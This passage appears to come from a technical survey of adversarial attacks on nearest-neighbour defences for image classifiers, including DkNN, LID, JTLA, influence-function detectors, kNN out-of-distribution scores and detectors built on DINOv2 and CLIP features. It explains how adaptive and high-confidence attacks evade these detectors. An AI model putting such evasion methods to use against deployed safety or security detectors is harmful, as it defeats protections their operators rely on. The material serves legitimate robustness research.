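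*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that conformal methods are highly susceptible to attack because they add assumptions that an attacker can easily violate. It also describes an attack that keeps the true label in the prediction set but adds so many others that the set becomes useless. The counterpart for DkNN is an attacker who wants the system to reject a legitimate input. This attacker's images need no credibility, because every one that the threshold catches would count as a success.

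A defender could also watch the stream of credibility scores for an unusual distribution. This would quickly reveal the smallest L2 attacks, whose credibility averages 0.05, compared with 0.66 for clean digits. But an attacker who can choose the credibility of each image could imitate the usual distribution. *Conformal Blindness* points out that exchangeable data imply uniform p-values, but the converse doesn't hold, so a normal-looking stream doesn't prove that the inputs are free of tampering.

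### Would a robust version of the guarantee help?

Several groups have extended the guarantee to attacked inputs. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, state the aim as a set that contains the true label with the chosen probability for every perturbation within a fixed radius r:

$$\Pr\big[\,y\in \bar C(\tilde x)\ \text{ for all } \tilde x \text{ with } \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le r\,\big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

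The usual method is to calculate how much a perturbation of a given size can raise the nonconformity, then raise the acceptance limit by the same amount. Gendler and colleagues average the nonconformity over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how quickly it can change as the input changes. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), later work found their formal guarantee invalid, and the corrected version often produces prediction sets that contain every label. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtain smaller sets with about 150 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, whereas earlier methods needed around 10,000.

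These methods solve a different problem from DkNN's. They keep the true label in the set by accepting labels more readily, while a credibility threshold is useful only if it rejects the wrong label. Suppose an attack gives a 4 the neighbours of a 9, so that 9 gets 225 votes and 4 gets 75. A loose enough limit on opposing votes accepts both labels, which at least signals doubt. But if 9 gets 294 of the 300 votes, a limit loose enough to keep the true label would accept any label with at least six votes. In both cases the wrong label is accepted, and more easily than under a stricter limit.

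The same applies to calibrating on attacked images, as Qian and Xing (2025) propose in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. They show that coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration. With a suitable strength, coverage for a 90% target stays within a tolerance such as 87% to 93% over a range of test-time attacks. A stronger calibration attack moves that range towards larger perturbations without widening it. All their experiments use single-step gradient attacks. Iterative attacks are usually stronger, so the range could be narrower against them.

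If DkNN were calibrated on attacked images, those images would have many more neighbours with labels different from their own, so any adversarial example would get a higher credibility score. In the toy case, the image with seven 4s and three 9s among its neighbours had a credibility of 0.1. If every calibration image had three or more neighbours with a different label, the same image would score 1.0.

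A defender can also keep the ordinary procedure and calculate how badly it could fail. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives certified limits on the loss of coverage for all perturbation sizes at once, using networks whose change in output is limited relative to the change in their input. A similar certificate for DkNN would have to limit how many of the 300 neighbours a perturbation can replace. A plain network magnifies small pixel changes so strongly that this limit would probably be too loose to be useful unless the network were first trained to be less sensitive.

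## Do other neighbour-based detectors and natural images give a different result?

Like DkNN, several other detectors judge an input by its nearest training examples. They measure the distance to those neighbours or compare the neighbours' labels with what is typical at each layer, and their designers usually tested them on small colour images as well as digits. The best-documented case went much like DkNN's. The designers' own adaptive attack failed almost completely, but other researchers then defeated the detector with an ordinary attack.

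### Distances instead of labels

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a score that ignores labels. In a space of m dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2^m, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance gives an estimate of the dimension around a point. If r_i(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

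$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbours at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 give an LID of 1.7. Four neighbours at distances 7, 7, 8 and 8 give an LID of 15, because all of them lie at or near the edge of the neighbourhood. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither value.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a high LID because they assume that natural images lie on surfaces of fairly low dimension. An attacker can change every pixel, which pushes the image off its surface, and its neighbours then come from several surfaces. Their detector computes the LID at every layer and feeds the values to a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on normal, noisy and attacked images.

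To save time, they look for neighbours in a random batch of only 100 normal images and use the nearest 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such a batch holds about ten images from each of the ten classes, so even a clean image's 20 neighbours must include images from other classes. The score therefore depends more on how the classes lie around an input than on its immediate surroundings.

The table shows how well the detector separated attacked images from normal and noisy ones, measured by AUROC, where guessing gives 50%.

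| Dataset | FGSM | BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | BIM, fixed number of steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LID detected attacked images only from the first fully connected layers onwards, and worked best at the softmax output. At the convolutional layers, an attacked image probably still lies among examples of its true class, as a clean image would. DkNN would count those neighbours against the predicted label, but LID doesn't use labels. It therefore gets little from the early layers, where representations are hardest for an attacker to move.

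### A failed adaptive attack and a simpler one that worked

Ma and colleagues also attacked their detector, by adding the LID to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x-x'\|_2^2+\alpha\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big)$$

The first loss term rewards a wrong label, and the second rewards a low LID at the layer before the softmax. The test used 1,000 images. When the detector used only the layer before the softmax, the attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. When the detector used all layers, it caught every attack.

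The objective set no limit on the size of the change, so failure on nearly every image suggests that the optimiser got stuck. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to LID's dependence on an image's neighbours. Unlike DkNN's vote, LID has a gradient, but the gradient depends on the distances to the current neighbours. To look ordinary, the image needs different neighbours, and improving the score for the current ones may not lead to that. When the attack penalised a high LID, it produced images that either kept the correct label or still set off the detector.

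They succeeded by ignoring the detector. They made high-confidence adversarial images, which give the wrong class a large lead, and allowed each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to change by at most 0.015. The network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector classed 97% of the attacked images as benign, compared with 98% of clean images. (Their summary table gives 5% accuracy at 0.031. A larger budget can't leave the defender better off, so the two figures must come from different runs or criteria.)

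Athalye and colleagues ask whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. The results in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) favour the second explanation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, detection rates fell when static attacks aimed for high confidence, probably because a high-confidence image lies well inside the wrong class, where the distances resemble those around a clean member of that class. LID was also ineffective against images crafted on a different network, which is worse for a defender because the attacker needs no access to the defended network.

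Ma and colleagues said that their attacks were not necessarily the strongest, and that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples.

### Comparing the labels with what is typical

DkNN treats all dissenting neighbours alike. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, use the whole distribution of labels instead. Let k_i be the number of neighbours with label i at one layer, and π_i the share that label usually has among the neighbours of clean images with the same predicted class. Their statistic for the layer is

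$$T=\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

which is 0 when the labels match the usual shares exactly and grows as they depart from them. Suppose that clean images predicted as "4" usually have 95% of their neighbours from class 4, 3% from class 9 and 0.2% from class 0. An image with seventeen 4s and three 9s among 20 neighbours has a statistic of 2.9, but one with seventeen 4s and three 0s has a statistic of 11.1. DkNN would count three dissenters in both cases. Raghuram and colleagues point out that DkNN's count is the special case with only two categories, the predicted class and everything else.

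The detector, called JTLA, works in four steps.

1. At each layer, compute the statistic for the predicted class, and again for each class that might be the true one.
2. Turn each value into a p-value by comparing it with the values of clean images.
3. Combine the p-values from the layers into one for each class.
4. Divide the largest combined p-value among the other classes by that of the predicted class, and flag the input if the logarithm of this ratio exceeds a threshold.

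The ratio is large when an image is atypical of its predicted class but typical of another class, as an adversarial image should be.

Raghuram and colleagues tested the use of several layers with two static attacks. One was PGD, an iterative attack similar to BIM, with a budget of 1/255, or one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack with no confidence margin. The table gives average precision, which is 1 when every attacked image scores higher than every clean one.

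| Layers used | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |
| Last three | 0.685 | 0.939 | 0.747 | 0.966 |
| Final layer only | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |

The early layers help on SVHN but add little on CIFAR-10. Detection is also much worse for PGD, even though the attack changes each pixel very little. Similarly, BIM fooled DkNN far more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

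### An adaptive attack on the label counts

The adaptive attack replaces each vote with a smooth weight. For class j, let

$$S_j=\sum_{\lambda}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\exp\left(-\frac{d\big(f_\lambda(x+\delta),f_\lambda(x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_\lambda^2}\right)$$

where d is the cosine distance and σ_λ is a scale for layer λ. A training example at distance σ_λ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance only 0.02. With true class y and target class t, the attacker minimises

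$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,(\log S_y-\log S_t)$$

The attack uses every example of the two classes, so the attacker does not have to choose guide samples, a weak point of several attacks on DkNN. The scales come from the neighbours of the clean image, and the target is the network's second most likely class. Raghuram and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network completely but may not know the detection threshold or which layers the detector uses.

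Raghuram and colleagues report the results as curves on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. JTLA did better than DkNN, LID and three other detectors in almost all cases, with exceptions under the adaptive attack. On SVHN, a detector that adds noise to the input and checks how the class scores change had higher average precision. On MNIST, the JTLA variant that the attack targeted did significantly worse as the perturbations grew. Another variant, which combines the layers differently, did best there, and they suggest that the attack had fitted to the first variant.

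This test is weaker than it appears. The attack counts as a success when the prediction changes, and the procedure looks for the smallest c that achieves this. The objective has no term that lowers the detector's final score, so for most images the attack should stop soon after the neighbours' labels change. DkNN's credibility was also low for images of this kind, and rose when Sitawarin and Wagner gave their attack a larger budget. A stricter test would keep optimising until the ratio of p-values fell below the threshold. The decline on MNIST with larger perturbations suggests that such an attack might succeed.

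DkNN did not do consistently well as a detector in these experiments. On MNIST under PGD, every method except DkNN and LID scored above 0.95 on a measure that covers only false-alarm rates up to 20%.

### Influence, graphs and encoders

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, check whether the neighbours are also the examples that matter to the prediction. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image z′ would change if training gave slightly more weight to a training example z:

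$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss. The detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training examples for an input, then measures their distance from the input in the network's representation and their rank among its neighbours. The most helpful examples tend to be close neighbours of a normal image but further away from an adversarial one. A logistic regression trained on normal and attacked images then classifies the input as normal or adversarial.

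On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Cohen and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection of six attacks on the plain network. They separately analyse a white-box attacker, who would have to produce an image whose neighbours and influences agree. Matching the representation of a guide image helps with both, because the loss gradient for the last layer's weights depends only on the final representation and the label. The gradients for earlier weights also depend on earlier layers, which are harder to match.

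The detector is also slow to attack directly, because computing one image's influences requires a pass over all 49,000 training examples. But Athalye and colleagues don't consider a defence more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

*MARGIN* (2017) links images that are neighbours in a network's latent space into a graph, and uses the graph to improve existing scores for detecting adversarial images. The new scores separated adversarial images from clean ones better than the original scores did under FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, but both attacks are static, meaning they are not adapted to the detector.

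In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) built an L-infinity attack specifically to evade their own detector. They train the network on adversarial examples, pass its intermediate representations through encoders, and run a nearest-neighbour classifier on the encoders' outputs. Because the defence combines adversarial training with a neighbour lookup, it is hard to tell how much the neighbours contribute. In Sitawarin and Wagner's tests on MNIST, adversarial training alone did better than the two together.

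### Distance to the k-th neighbour

A related task is to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution, such as a photograph of an animal that the classifier has no class for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each representation to length 1 and rejects an input if its k-th nearest training example is too far away. With z for the input's scaled representation and z₍k₎ for that example's, the system accepts the input if

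$$r_k(z)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2\le\tau$$

for a chosen threshold τ. The method makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, and approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

The score was not designed for inputs that someone has altered to pass, and the triangle inequality shows why a feature adversary is a threat to it. Suppose an attacker brings the altered image within distance ρ of a guide, measured between scaled representations. The guide's k nearest examples then all lie within r_k(guide) + ρ of the altered image, so

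$$r_k(\text{altered image})\le r_k(\text{guide})+\rho$$

If the guide's k-th neighbour is at distance 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, any match within less than 0.2 of the guide passes. The attacker can choose a guide with many close neighbours and keep it fixed, which avoids the changing neighbours that made the first attack on LID fail.

A close match to the guide also gives the altered image nearly the same LID, because each of its sorted neighbour distances differs from the guide's by at most ρ. A defender therefore gains little against a close match by adding a distance check to a label check at the same layer. The attacker's difficulty is getting a close match at every layer the defence examines.

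The closest measured example on photographs is Khan and Krawczyk's attack, but it targeted the distance to the single nearest patch rather than the distance to the k-th neighbour of a whole image.

### Are photographs easier to attack than digits?

Papernot and McDaniel provide the best comparison because they ran the same attack, BIM, against the same defence, DkNN, on both MNIST and SVHN. The attack lowered accuracy almost as far on SVHN as on MNIST, with a fifth of the perturbation budget. The high-confidence attack on LID used a perturbation of 0.015 on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of the 0.2 that Sitawarin and Wagner allowed on MNIST, but this comparison is weaker because the defences differ. For images of this size, results on MNIST probably make the defences look stronger than they are.

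The effect of image size on these attacks is less clear. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 size of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. But enlarging images by repeating their pixels increases the distances between them by the same factor, so the larger L2 size doesn't necessarily help the attacker. The ASK attack left a neighbour lookup with lower accuracy on Imagenette photographs than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have ten classes.

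The lookups in that test covered only one or two blocks of layers. Raghuram and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues included DkNN in their comparisons, but only on images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. None of these experiments tests the full defence on large photographs from many classes.

The number of classes could matter more than the number of pixels. The first-layer check is strict on MNIST because clean digits have so few neighbours from other classes. For photographs, nearness in low-level features is a poor guide to what the image shows. Suppose that a clean photograph typically has 70 of its 75 first-layer neighbours from other classes. Calibration images would then have high nonconformities too, and an attacker who ignored the first layer would lose only about five votes compared with a clean image. The first-layer check, which was the hardest to pass on digits, would then have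 little effect.

The ImageNet feature adversaries give similar evidence, since they matched their guides closely only at late layers. If the early layers carry little weight in the credibility score, a late-layer match may be enough. Dubey and colleagues' web-scale lookup, the only neighbour defence so far with results on full ImageNet, also gave only limited protection against informed attackers.

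### Do pretrained features help the defender?

A defender can also use the features of a large pretrained model unchanged, but the attacker can then often obtain the same model. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studies this for detectors that tell synthetic images from real ones using the frozen vision transformers CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. The attacks are grey-box, meaning the attacker has only partial information about the detector. One of them changes the image by following gradients on the transformer's output features, much as a feature adversary does.

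The strongest attack beat the others against all three, but neither it nor PGD succeeded more than 62% of the time against DINOv2. *Backbone is All You Need* attributes this to DINOv2's training on both whole images and patches, which makes the model learn the structure of objects, whereas CLIP is trained to match images to text.

DINOv2 may be somewhat harder to attack, but a success rate of up to 62% is still high for a security system. Khan and Krawczyk's detector also used DINOv2 features, and their attack pushed its performance well below chance. The two results are compatible because the attackers knew different things, and one detector used a trained classifier while the other used distances to stored patches. They show that using DINOv2 features is not enough to protect a neighbour score.

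*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses the sensitivity of pretrained features to detect attacks. Its detector compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of a fixed set of written prompts, and does not need access to the attacked model or knowledge of the attack. The prompts replace training neighbours, so the neighbour set does not change during an attack. An attacker who knows the prompts could add the image's similarities to them directly to the objective, since these similarities have a gradient with respect to the pixels.
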